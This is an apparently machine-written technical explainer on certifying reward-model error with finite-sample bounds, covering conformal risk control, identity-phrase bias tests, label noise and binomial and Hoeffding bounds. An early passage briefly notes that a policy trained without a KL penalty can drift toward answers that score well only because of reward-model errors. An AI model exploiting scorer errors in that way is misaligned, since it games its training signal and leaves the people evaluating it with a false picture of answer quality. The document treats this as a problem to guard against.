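# Finite-sample statistical guarantees for reward models: what can be certified and what cannot

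## Reward models and the two kinds of guarantee

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score. Developers of large language models train it to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, then use the score where asking people would be too slow or too expensive. Scores sometimes conflict with human judgements. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing scores with new human judgements, which are scarce because they are expensive. A finite-sample guarantee is a proven upper limit on the error, based on the few hundred or few thousand judgements available.

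Reward models are used in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its usual three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, a language model already trained on a large body of text learns to imitate good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that get higher scores from the reward model. The second stage uses comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

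### From comparisons to a score

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the annotator preferred that answer. The record contains the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y^+$ and the rejected answer $y^-$. It doesn't include how much better the preferred answer was, or whether the annotator chose it for the name or the advice.

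Most developers turn such records into a score with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference in quality:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

If two responses have equal quality, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A quality gap of 1 raises the better response's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, started from a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion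 parameters and got the best results from a single pass over the comparisons.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score changes none of the predicted preferences. A raw score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and anyone who wants to use a cut-off such as "accept everything above 3" needs separate evidence about the answers that score above 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the annotators who supply the labels work under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Some reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. A reward model's "error" is a disagreement with the recorded human label, which is usually, but not always, a disagreement with the truth.

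Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of *policy* and the symbol $\pi$, so that its average score rises:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

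The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, the policy can drift towards answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

### Why a benchmark score is only an estimate

Developers mostly report the quality of a reward model as its accuracy on a benchmark. One widely cited benchmark is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Most of its prompts have one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the correct answer highest, so random guessing gets 25% of these prompts right. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, but only 160 are in the domain on following precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u".

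The reward model with the best overall average in 2025 scored 66.3% in that domain, or 106 of 160 prompts. Another 160 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different count, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the score runs from about 59% to 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got seven fewer prompts right, and its score of 61.9% falls within that range.

Larger samples reduce the uncertainty. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, has between 767 and 1,074 pairs per domain and reports 95% Wilson intervals, a common interval for proportions, of roughly three points either way. This is better practice than reporting a bare percentage. However, the Wilson interval relies on a bell-curve approximation, so its real confidence level is close to 95% but not guaranteed to reach it. The interval also applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark.

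An audit needs firmer guarantees than that. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains the two terms usually used to describe them. *Finite-sample* means that the guarantee holds at the auditor's actual sample size, whether 50 or 5,000, and not only in the limit of infinite data. *Distribution-free* means that it holds for any distribution of prompts, answers and labels. The auditor does not have to assume that the reward model is accurate or that the Bradley–Terry formula describes real annotators. If the reward model is poor, the bound is still valid but too loose to be useful.

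One assumption remains, about how the auditor got the sample.

### The terms, with an example of each

Suppose a company runs an assistant for health questions and has a log of 50,000 prompts, each with two candidate answers. An internal or external auditor hires nurses to say which answer is better.

A *loss* is a bounded number measuring how bad one case is. The simplest choice here is 1 if the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the nurse ranked lower (a *pairwise error*) and 0 otherwise. A loss can also reflect severity. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that reads brain scans, where missing a stroke has a loss of 100 and missing a normal scan has a loss of 0.1. In the health log, ranking a dangerous dose above a safe one might have a loss of 1, and ranking clumsy prose above clear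 prose a loss of 0.1.

The *risk* is the average loss over a stated distribution of cases. If the reward model would get 6,000 of the 50,000 pairs wrong, its pairwise risk on the log is 12%. Nobody has labelled the whole log, so the true risk is unknown and the auditor has to bound it.

The auditor does this from a *held-out sample*, a set of labelled examples that were not used to train or select the reward model. For example, the auditor might draw 1,000 pairs at random from the log once the reward model is final. If a developer instead tries ten reward models on those pairs and keeps the best, the sample is no longer held out, and the chosen model's low error on it is partly due to luck.

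A *group* is a named subset of cases, such as the pairs with a Spanish prompt. If one prompt in ten is Spanish and the overall risk is 12%, the risk could be 30% on the Spanish prompts and 10% on the others.

*Exchangeability* means that reordering the held-out cases and the new case doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. If 1,000 held-out pairs and one new pair are drawn at random from the log without replacement, the 1,001 pairs are also exchangeable, though not quite independent, because no pair can be drawn twice. Labels from January are not exchangeable with a case from June if the company launched a children's version in March.

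Exchangeability implies that, if there are no ties, the new case is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 scores. Many of the proofs in this field rely on little more than this fact.

### The two guarantees side by side

An auditor often uses the held-out sample $S$ to choose something, typically a threshold, and then wants to know how well the choice will do on new cases. Let $L(S,Z)$ be the loss on a new case $Z$ when the threshold comes from $S$, and let $R(S)$ be the average of that loss over new cases with $S$ held fixed. $R(S)$ is the risk of the threshold the auditor chose, and both the threshold and its risk vary with the sample.

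| | Marginal guarantee | High-probability guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| In symbols | $\mathbb{E}[L(S,Z)] \le \alpha$ | $P_S\big(R(S) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta$ |
| In words | The loss is at most $\alpha$ on average over both the draw of the sample and the new case | For all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible samples, the risk of the resulting threshold is at most $\alpha$ |
| Limits | The mean of $R(S)$ | An upper quantile of $R(S)$ |
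| Usual assumption | Exchangeability | Independent draws |

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves a marginal guarantee for any bounded loss that never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. Bates and colleagues aim for the high-probability version and suggest 10% as a representative value of $\delta$.

A marginal guarantee bounds the average risk over samples, so low risk on some samples can offset high risk on others. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the definition alone allows one sample in ten to lead to a threshold with a risk of 50%, provided the other nine lead to a risk of zero. A high-probability guarantee does imply a marginal one, at level $\alpha+\delta$, when the loss is between 0 and 1.

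### A good average and a bad draw

A very small audit shows the difference between the two kinds of guarantee. The health company wants a threshold score above which answers go out without human review. The nurses have collected 19 unacceptable answers, drawn independently from all the unacceptable answers the assistant produces. The auditor sets the threshold at the highest score among these 19 answers. A failure is a new unacceptable answer that scores above the threshold.

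The marginal guarantee follows from ranks. The new unacceptable answer and the 19 old ones are all equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one scores highest with probability 1/20. On average, 5% of unacceptable answers are therefore accepted.

A threshold set from one particular sample can let through more than the advertised 5% of unacceptable answers. Let $q$ be the score that exactly 10% of all unacceptable answers exceed. The auditor's threshold falls below $q$ only if all 19 sampled answers do. Each does so with probability 0.9, and the draws are independent, so the probability is $0.9^{19}$, or 13.5%. About one in seven auditors who follow the procedure correctly will therefore get a threshold that lets through more than 10%, twice the advertised rate. By the same calculation, about 38% will get one that lets through more than 5%, and 1.4% will get one that lets through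 more than 20%. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the general formula, of which this is the simplest case. An auditor cannot tell from the 19 scores whether their threshold lets through more than 5%.

Using 59 unacceptable answers instead of 19 fixes this. The same rule then keeps the failure rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of possible samples, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The average failure rate is then 1/60, or 1.7%. The extra confidence therefore requires a much stricter threshold than a guarantee on the average alone would, which leaves more acceptable answers waiting for review.

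A large sample does not by itself turn a marginal guarantee into a high-probability one. For a standard marginal method with 500 held-out cases and a target of 10%, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) puts the chance of drawing a sample that gives a true error rate above 10% at 48%. The excess is usually small at this sample size, because the error rate has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points across samples. When it exceeds the target, it is typically around 11%, though with 19 cases the excess can be serious.

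Multiplying 0.9 by itself required independence; exchangeability would not have been enough. Suppose the log contains only 20 unacceptable answers, the auditor draws 19 of them without replacement, and the new case is the one left over. The marginal 5% guarantee still holds, but once the 19 are drawn, the last answer is no longer random, and in 5% of draws it is certain to fail. The same happens if the auditor draws 999 answers from a log of 1,000 and sets the threshold for a 5% failure rate. In practice, a modest random sample from a very large log is close enough to independent that this matters little.

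The high-probability guarantee has several names in the literature. Calafiore calls it calibration-conditional, Hultberg and colleagues call it sample-conditional, and *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) uses the term training-conditional.

The high-probability guarantee is usually the better choice for an audit. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), an overview of these methods, makes the same point more cautiously. An auditor draws one sample and issues one *certificate*, a written guarantee that names the property, the bound, the confidence, the population and the assumptions. Whoever relies on that certificate gains nothing from better results on other samples the auditor might have drawn. A marginal guarantee suits a developer who resets a threshold every week from fresh labels and cares about the average over the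 year. With either guarantee, the auditor should fix the sample size in advance. Hultberg and colleagues show that if labels keep arriving and the auditor keeps recomputing the threshold, the usual high-probability corrections will, under mild conditions, repeatedly fail at some sample sizes. They derive a larger correction that holds at all sample sizes at once.

An auditor of a reward model first asks which property to certify, how large the error can be, and where to set the threshold for trusting the score. The auditor then checks whether the guarantee extends to the groups that matter and whether the held-out sample matches the cases it is meant to represent. Finally, the auditor asks how much of the guarantee still holds after a policy is trained against the score.

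## Choosing a property that can be certified

A certificate bounds an average loss, so the auditor has to choose the loss before collecting labels. The loss needs a known range, usually 0 to 1, and the auditor must be able to compute it on every held-out case.

The range of the loss matters because a sample can miss rare disasters. Suppose one answer in 10,000 does 50,000 points of harm and the others do none, so the average harm is 5 points. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains no harmful ones about 90% of the time, and the auditor then measures an average of zero. If harm has no upper limit, no statistical method can rule out such a case from the sample alone. If the loss cannot exceed 1, answers this rare add at most 0.0001 to the risk.

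Missing labels are a more ordinary problem. If the nurses skip the 8% of pairs they find hardest, the bound covers only the easier 92%. The auditor can count every skipped pair as a loss of 1. The certificate then covers the whole log, but the bound rises by up to eight percentage points.

### Errors against a human label

The simplest candidate is the pairwise error, which is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 otherwise:

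$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = \mathbf{1}\{\, r(x,y^+) \le r(x,y^-) \,\}$$

Equal scores count as errors, since otherwise a reward model that gave every answer the same score would have a perfect record.

A severity-weighted error multiplies this by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\ell_{\text{sev}} = w(x,y^+,y^-)\,\ell_{\text{pair}}$$

Suppose the reward model gets 120 of 1,000 health pairs wrong. In 10 of them it scores a dangerous dose higher (weight 1), and in 110 it scores clumsy prose higher (weight 0.1). The pairwise error is 12% and the weighted error is 2.1%. A reward model with 21 dangerous errors and no others would have the same weighted error, so an auditor who mainly cares about doses should certify the rate of dangerous errors separately. The auditor should also fix the weights before anyone knows which pairs the reward model got wrong, because people may be tempted to call an error minor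 after seeing it.

Both losses measure the reward model's performance on the sampled pairs, but a low loss does not guarantee that a policy trained on the model's scores will be good.

### Changing only an identity phrase

Some properties need no human label. Let $x'$ be the prompt $x$ with one identity phrase altered, such as "I am a man" to "I am a woman". The loss is 1 if the reward model's verdict on the same two answers changes:

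$$\ell_{\text{flip}} = \mathbf{1}\{\, \operatorname{sign}[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)] \ne \operatorname{sign}[r(x',y_1)-r(x',y_2)] \,\}$$

The auditor can compute this loss for all 50,000 prompts in the health log, so they need a statistical bound only for future prompts. But the loss measures only consistency, so a reward model that always scores the longer answer higher does perfectly on it, even when the longer answer is worse. Some changes in preference are also correct. Good advice about iron intake, for example, differs between men and women, so someone still has to decide for which prompts the phrase should make no difference.

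Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, ran a related test in which they put the identity phrase in front of the answer. They trained reward models on public preference datasets, including posts from a Reddit forum for legal advice, where upvotes stand in for human preferences. Their first measure, *auto-influence*, compares an answer $a$ with itself under two different phrases, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

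$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,a)} \mathbf{1}\{\, p_1{+}a \text{ beats } p_2{+}a \,\} - \frac{1}{2}$$

An insensitive reward model would have $\omega$ near zero. The second measure, *cross-influence*, is the change in accuracy when the better and worse answers get different phrases. It does require preference labels.

On the legal advice data, a reward model built on Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 79% when no phrase was added to the answers. It preferred an answer beginning "I am a woman." to the same answer without a phrase in 98.8% of cases. That number overstates the gender effect, because "I am a man." also beat the bare answer in 93% of cases. In the more informative comparison between the two phrases, "I am a woman." won about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse answer cut accuracy by 18 points, and adding it only to the better answer raised accuracy by 9. When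 both answers had the same phrase, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

The bias seems to come mostly from the preference data. Before preference training, the underlying language models favoured different phrases. After training on the Reddit data, they consistently favoured "I am a woman." among the gender phrases and "I am black." among the racial ones. On a dataset from Anthropic with machine-written answers, the reward models instead preferred answers with no phrase.

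Kumar and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 98.8% preference, but it could explain some of the accuracy changes of one or two points. An auditor could easily add a bound to the auto-influence measure, because each comparison has only two outcomes. Several answers may belong to the same Reddit post, so the auditor should sample one answer per post to keep the cases independent. Because $\omega$ is an average, it could be zero for a reward model that favoured women's answers on family law and men's on contract law. The flip loss counts every change of verdict, so opposite changes do not cancel.

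### Differences between groups

For a comparison between groups $g$ and $h$, the property is the difference $R_g - R_h$, where $R_g$ is the average pairwise error in group $g$. To bound this difference from above, the auditor subtracts a lower bound on $R_h$ from an upper bound on $R_g$, which requires enough labels from both groups.

Comparing mean scores is cheaper, because it needs no preference labels:

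$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_g[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_h[r(x,y)]\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

The auditor only has to bound the scores by cutting them off at fixed limits. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, used this kind of parity to test eight reward models. Their groups were eight academic subjects, such as physics and economics, which they treat as occupational groups. For each subject, they took 2,000 papers from arXiv. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the answer was the real abstract. They argue that a fair reward model should give each subject the same average score, because experts wrote all the texts.

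None of the eight did. Song and colleagues used analysis of variance, which tests whether group means differ by more than chance would explain. The F statistic is around 1 when there is no real difference, and here it ranged from 70 to 518. A follow-up test found significant differences in 23 to 26 of the 28 pairs of subjects, depending on the reward model.

Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation. But with 16,000 texts, even modest differences are highly significant. The F statistics imply that the subject accounts for about 3% of the variation in scores for the least affected reward model and 18% for the most affected. A certificate also needs an upper bound on the gap, which a small p-value doesn't provide.

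It is harder to tell whether the gaps are unfair. Song and colleagues assume that the abstracts are equally good in every subject, but they have no human judgements to check this. Five of the other seven reward models rank the subjects much as Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B does, with correlations above 0.8, and Song and colleagues read this as a sign of systemic bias. The rankings would also be similar if economists wrote better or worse abstracts than physicists.

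They also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, but their measure of fairness is questionable. They divide the largest gap between two subjects by the average score, and get values from 9.78% to 262.89%, plus one of −111.52% for a reward model with a negative average. If two groups average 1 and 2 points, the gap is 67% of the overall mean. Adding 10 points to every score changes no preference, but reduces this figure to 9%. Nemotron has the second-smallest gap on this measure but the second-largest F statistic.

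Even the undivided gap is hard to interpret, because Bradley–Terry training does not determine the constant added to all the scores for a given prompt. If a reward model adds 2 points to every answer to an economics prompt, its ranking of answers to each prompt stays the same, but the gap between economics and physics shifts by 2 points. This shift is harmless in best-of-N sampling, which only compares answers to the same prompt, but harmful when a developer applies one cut-off score to all subjects. For most audits, the difference in pairwise error is the better property to certify, despite the cost of the labels.

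### Why the true reward cannot be certified directly

A developer might want to certify something stronger, for example that a score is within half a point of the true reward, the hidden quality in the Bradley–Terry formula. The free constants rule this out for single answers. That leaves the gap between two answers to the same prompt:

$$u^* = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

No held-out record contains this gap. Each record has a nurse's choice, which is a single random draw whose probabilities depend on the gap. If the nurse picked the first answer, the gap could be 3, but it could also be −1, where a nurse would still pick the first answer 27% of the time. The auditor therefore cannot compute the error in the estimated gap for even one pair, and cannot average the errors across pairs.

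*Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) presents an indirect method, LatentCP, that applies to any hidden quantity that governs something observable. In one application, the number of wildfires in a part of California is observable and the underlying fire rate is hidden. The auditor needs a correct formula for the probability of each observation given the hidden value, but doesn't need to know how the hidden values are distributed. For preferences, the formula can be the Bradley–Terry model.

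The method starts from conformal prediction, which turns any score into sets of labels with guaranteed *coverage*, the probability that the set contains the actual label. The auditor picks a target error rate $\alpha$ for the hidden gap and a smaller one, $\gamma$, for the labels. Then:

1. From held-out comparisons, build a set of plausible labels for the new pair that misses the actual label with probability at most $\gamma$.
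2. For every possible gap $u$, use the preference model to calculate the probability of a label outside that set.
3. Keep the values of $u$ for which this probability is at most $\gamma/\alpha$.

The proof applies Markov's inequality to the probability calculated in step 2. At the true gap, this probability averages at most $\gamma$, because it is the chance that the label set misses. A non-negative quantity with mean at most $\gamma$ exceeds $\gamma/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, so the final set misses the true gap at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time.

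Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, apply this to human preferences and work out the cost of a wrong preference model. (DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.) Let $\Delta$ be the average total variation distance between the real label probabilities and those the preference model gives at the true gap. With two possible labels, this distance is the difference between two percentages. If the model gives an answer an 80% chance of winning and nurses actually choose it 77% of the time, the distance is 0.03. The coverage theorem is:

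$$P\big(u^* \notin \widehat{U}\big) \le \min\{1,\ \alpha(1+\Delta/\gamma)\}$$

Here $\widehat{U}$ is the set of gaps the auditor keeps. The theorem assumes that the old and new pairs, together with their hidden gaps, are exchangeable, and that the labels are independent given the pairs and gaps. The extra term appears because the average in the proof can now be as large as $\gamma+\Delta$.

With $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.10$, values that Liu, Xu and colleagues often use, the auditor keeps a gap if the preference model puts at most a third of the probability outside the label set. When the label set contains only "first answer better", only gaps where the first answer wins at least two times in three remain, so $u \ge \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. When the label set contains both labels, every gap remains, so the auditor learns nothing. With a perfect preference model, the set of remaining gaps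 misses the true gap at most 30% of the time. This limit is 39% when $\Delta = 0.03$ and 60% when $\Delta = 0.10$.

Stricter targets are more fragile. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, a single-label set implies a gap of at least $\ln 4$ (about 1.39), but the same $\Delta$ of 0.03 raises the limit from 10% to 25%. The label sets also need 98% coverage, so most of them will contain both labels unless the reward model is excellent.

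Uninformative sets are common even at 90% coverage. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested a small language model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, and the sets contained an average of 1.66 of the two possible labels, so about two thirds of pairs got both. A set with both labels can never be wrong, so all the misses fall on the remaining third of pairs. If the overall limit on misses were 30%, the theorem alone would allow up to 90% of the informative sets to miss.

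The method can do much better than its bound. Liu, Xu and colleagues assigned known rewards to real answers, simulated rankings from them and disturbed the rankings in two ways, by up to 10%. The sets contained the assigned rewards about 98% of the time, against a target of 70%. But these disturbances were mild and artificial, and real annotators may depart from the model in other ways.

The value of $\Delta$ also depends on how the true reward is defined. For a single pair, any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap. If the true gap is defined as that value, $\Delta$ is zero, but the "true reward" then only restates how often people prefer one answer. If the true reward means something more, such as medical accuracy, $\Delta$ depends on how far nurses' choices stray from accuracy, which cannot be measured from preference labels alone. A certificate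 for the true reward therefore has to state the limit on $\Delta$ as an assumption.

### Whose judgement is the label?

Pairwise error can be measured without observing the hidden rewards, but it depends on whose label is used. Suppose six of ten nurses prefer answer A, and the reward model also scores A higher. The loss is 0 if the label is the majority vote, but if the label comes from one nurse chosen at random, the loss is 1 with probability 0.4. The auditor can also define the loss as the share of all ten nurses who disagree with the model, which here is 0.4.

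If the nurses split this way on every pair, a reward model that always sides with the majority has an error of 0% against the majority vote and 40% against individual nurses, and no reward model could have a lower error against individual nurses. So an error of 25% may be excellent or poor, depending on how much the annotators disagree with each other. If one nurse labels the whole sample, the certificate covers agreement with that nurse.

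*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of calibrating on voted labels in the diagnosis of skin conditions, where dermatologists often disagree. Prediction sets calibrated this way for 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when judged against the experts' individual opinions. The sets were too small because voting had removed the disagreement from the labels. Adding annotators would not necessarily help, because much of the disagreement is real and would remain.

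The opposite substitution, calibrating on noisier labels to cover cleaner ones, tends to be safer. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated on a single annotator's labels for small photographs and tested against the majority vote of about 50 people. The two differed on about 5% of images. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93% because the noisier labels led to larger prediction sets.

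The same reasoning works for pairwise error if the mistakes in the labels are random. Suppose the true error is $e$ and annotators flip each label with probability $\epsilon$, regardless of what the reward model does. The auditor then observes:

$$e_{\text{obs}} = e + \epsilon(1-2e)$$

With a true error of 5% and 20% of labels flipped, the observed error is 23%. An upper bound on the observed error also bounds the true error, as long as the true error is below 50%, but it may be very loose.

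Mistakes that the annotators and the reward model share are more dangerous. If nurses mislabel 50 of 1,000 pairs because they prefer a confident tone, a reward model that has learned the same preference will agree with those 50 wrong labels. If it disagrees with the nurses on 60 other pairs, the observed error is 6% but the true error is 11%. The true error can exceed the observed error by at most the share of wrong labels. An auditor who can defend a limit of 5% on that share can therefore add five percentage points to the bound without assuming anything about which labels are wrong.

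Conformal methods have the same weakness. Einbinder and colleagues prove that coverage survives uniformly random label flips under conditions on the classifier, but that any non-trivial noise will reduce coverage for some score function. In their simulations, coverage fell when annotators mistook the rarest class for the most common one. A nurse who overlooks rare but dangerous answers would make this kind of mistake. As with pairwise error, a known limit on the noise allows a correction, but Einbinder and colleagues warn that such a limit is hard to estimate. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to other losses, such as the proportion of positives missed.

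Other researchers try to remove the excess caution. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) introduces methods that adapt to label contamination. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya, 2025) estimates the threshold that clean labels would have given.

An auditor who pays for five labels per pair will want to use them all. This is easy for pairwise error, because the share of nurses who disagree with the reward model gives one loss per pair. Prediction sets are harder, because entering the same pair five times breaks exchangeability with the new pair. Stutz and colleagues draw several labels per case from the experts' opinions and can prove coverage of only $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for a target of 90%, although the coverage they observe is close to 90%. Setting aside part of the held-out sample for a correction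 raises the guarantee to $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is a small failure probability the auditor chooses. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another construction, which uses all the labels and guarantees the full $1-\alpha$.

### What to do with ties

Annotators often find two answers equally good, and many developers drop such pairs. Suppose the nurses call 300 of 1,000 health pairs ties, and the reward model gets 70 of the other 700 wrong. The error rate depends heavily on what the auditor does with the ties:

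| Treatment of the 300 ties | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 70/700 = 10% |
| Count each as 0 | 70/1,000 = 7% |
| Count each as ½ | 220/1,000 = 22% |
| Count each as 1 | 370/1,000 = 37% |

Counting a tie as ½ gives about the same result as forcing the nurses to choose, if they then choose at random. Counting it as 0 makes sense when either answer would do. Dropping ties also gives a valid bound, but only for pairs on which nurses have a preference. Nobody knows whether a new pair is one of these until a nurse has looked at it.

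The same thing happens when a developer keeps only the pairs on which most annotators agree. The error rate usually falls because the sample no longer includes the hard cases, but the assistant's users will still ask about them.

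## Bounding the error rate of a fixed reward model, overall and by group

The simplest audit is of a reward model that will not be tuned further. Suppose the health company draws 2,000 pairs at random from its log, and nurses say which answer in each pair is better. The reward model disagrees with the nurses on 400 pairs, so its observed pairwise error is 20%. The auditor wants an upper bound on the true risk and sets $\delta = 0.05$, so the bound may fail for at most 5% of possible samples.

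### Inverting a binomial test

If the draws are independent and the risk is $p$, the number of errors has a binomial distribution. The probability of $k$ errors or fewer among $n$ pairs is:

$$F(k;n,p) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The auditor tries every value of $p$ and works out how often it would lead to a result at least as good as the observed one. A risk of 25% would lead to 400 errors or fewer less than once in a million samples, so the auditor rules it out. A risk of 21% would do so in 14% of samples, so it remains possible. The bound $U$ is the value at which this probability is exactly $\delta$:

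$$F(k;n,U) = \delta$$

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It comes from inverting a test, which *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) defines as keeping every value that a hypothesis test doesn't reject.

The proof is short. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, differentiate $F$ with respect to $p$ and find that nearly all the terms cancel:

$$\frac{dF}{dp} = -n\binom{n-1}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-1-k} < 0$$

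So $F$ falls as $p$ rises and equals $\delta$ at only one point. Let $R$ be the true risk. The bound is below $R$ only if $F(k;n,R) < \delta$, which means the sample had unusually few errors. By the definition of $F$, such samples have a total probability of at most $\delta$.

The auditor can compute $U$ with a standard software function as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. Bayesian statisticians also use the beta distribution to describe prior beliefs, but as *RubricWorld* (2026) points out, here it is only a way of computing the bound. For 400 errors in 2,000 pairs, the bound is 21.5%.

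Statisticians call this bound "exact", a word that *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) warns is easy to misread. The confidence level is at least 95%, and usually somewhat higher, because the number of errors is a whole number. In *Position*, a paper on error bars for language-model benchmarks, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide and prefer Wilson or Bayesian ones. That is reasonable for comparing models, but not for a certificate, which needs a guaranteed confidence level.

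The choice of method hardly matters with 2,000 pairs, since the usual bell-curve approximation also gives 21.5%, but it matters more in small samples. In simulated benchmarks of 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% bell-curve intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When a model makes no errors in the sample, the bell-curve interval has zero width, even though the sample doesn't prove that the model never fails.

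The binomial formula also requires each case to contribute one independent outcome. *TRUST* (2026), on breast cancer screening, therefore counts each examination once, even though an examination contains several images. Preference data has the same problem when prompts or annotators repeat, which a later section covers.

### The zero-error rule

If the sample contains no errors, the binomial sum has a single term, $(1-p)^n$, and the bound is:

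$$U = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

To certify that the risk is at most $\alpha$, the auditor therefore needs:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, this is 299 cases for a limit of 1% and 59 for a limit of 5% (as in the earlier threshold example). A simpler version, $n \ge \ln(1/\delta)/\alpha$, requires slightly more cases but is easier to remember, because $\ln 20 \approx 3$ makes it about $3/\alpha$ at 95% confidence. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) uses it to get about 3,000 cases for a limit of 0.1%.

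No audit can certify with 95% confidence that a reward model's risk is at most 5% using fewer than 59 independent cases, because a model with a risk just above 5% would make no errors on a smaller sample more than 5% of the time. With 59 cases, a single error fails the audit, so a model with a true risk of only 1% has a 45% chance of failing. If the auditor plans for 124 cases instead, the certificate allows up to two errors, and the same model passes 87% of the time. If the auditor starts with 59 cases and adds more only after an error, a bad model has two ways to pass, and the chance of wrongly certifying it is no longer limited to 5%.

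### Losses between 0 and 1

The binomial formula applies only when every loss is exactly 0 or 1. Suppose 20 of the 400 errors involve dangerous advice and have weight 1, and the other 380 involve clumsy prose and have weight 0.1. The average weighted loss is then 2.9%, and the auditor needs a bound that allows fractional losses.

The best-known one is Hoeffding's, from 1963. Hoeffding proved that for any loss $X$ between 0 and 1 with mean $R$, and any $\lambda$:

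$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(\lambda(R-X)-\lambda^2/8\big)\big] \le 1$$

Multiplying these factors over $n$ independent cases gives a product whose mean is also at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the product reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. Choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{8\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ and solving for $R$ gives the bound:

$$R \le \bar{X} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 2,000 cases, Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of 2.7 percentage points regardless of the losses. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains that the bound in effect assumes a variance of 1/4, the largest possible for losses between 0 and 1. The weighted loss here has a variance of 0.011, so most of the margin is unnecessary. The excess is largest for good reward models. With no errors, Hoeffding's bound needs 600 cases to reach 5%, ten times as many as the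 exact binomial bound.

Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the sample instead. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the usual version, due to Maurer and Pontil, where $V$ is the sample variance:

$$R \le \bar{X} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The last term is needed because the true variance is unknown. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that this term can make the bound looser than Hoeffding's at moderate sample sizes. At 95% confidence, the bound is always looser with 51 cases or fewer, even if every loss is identical.

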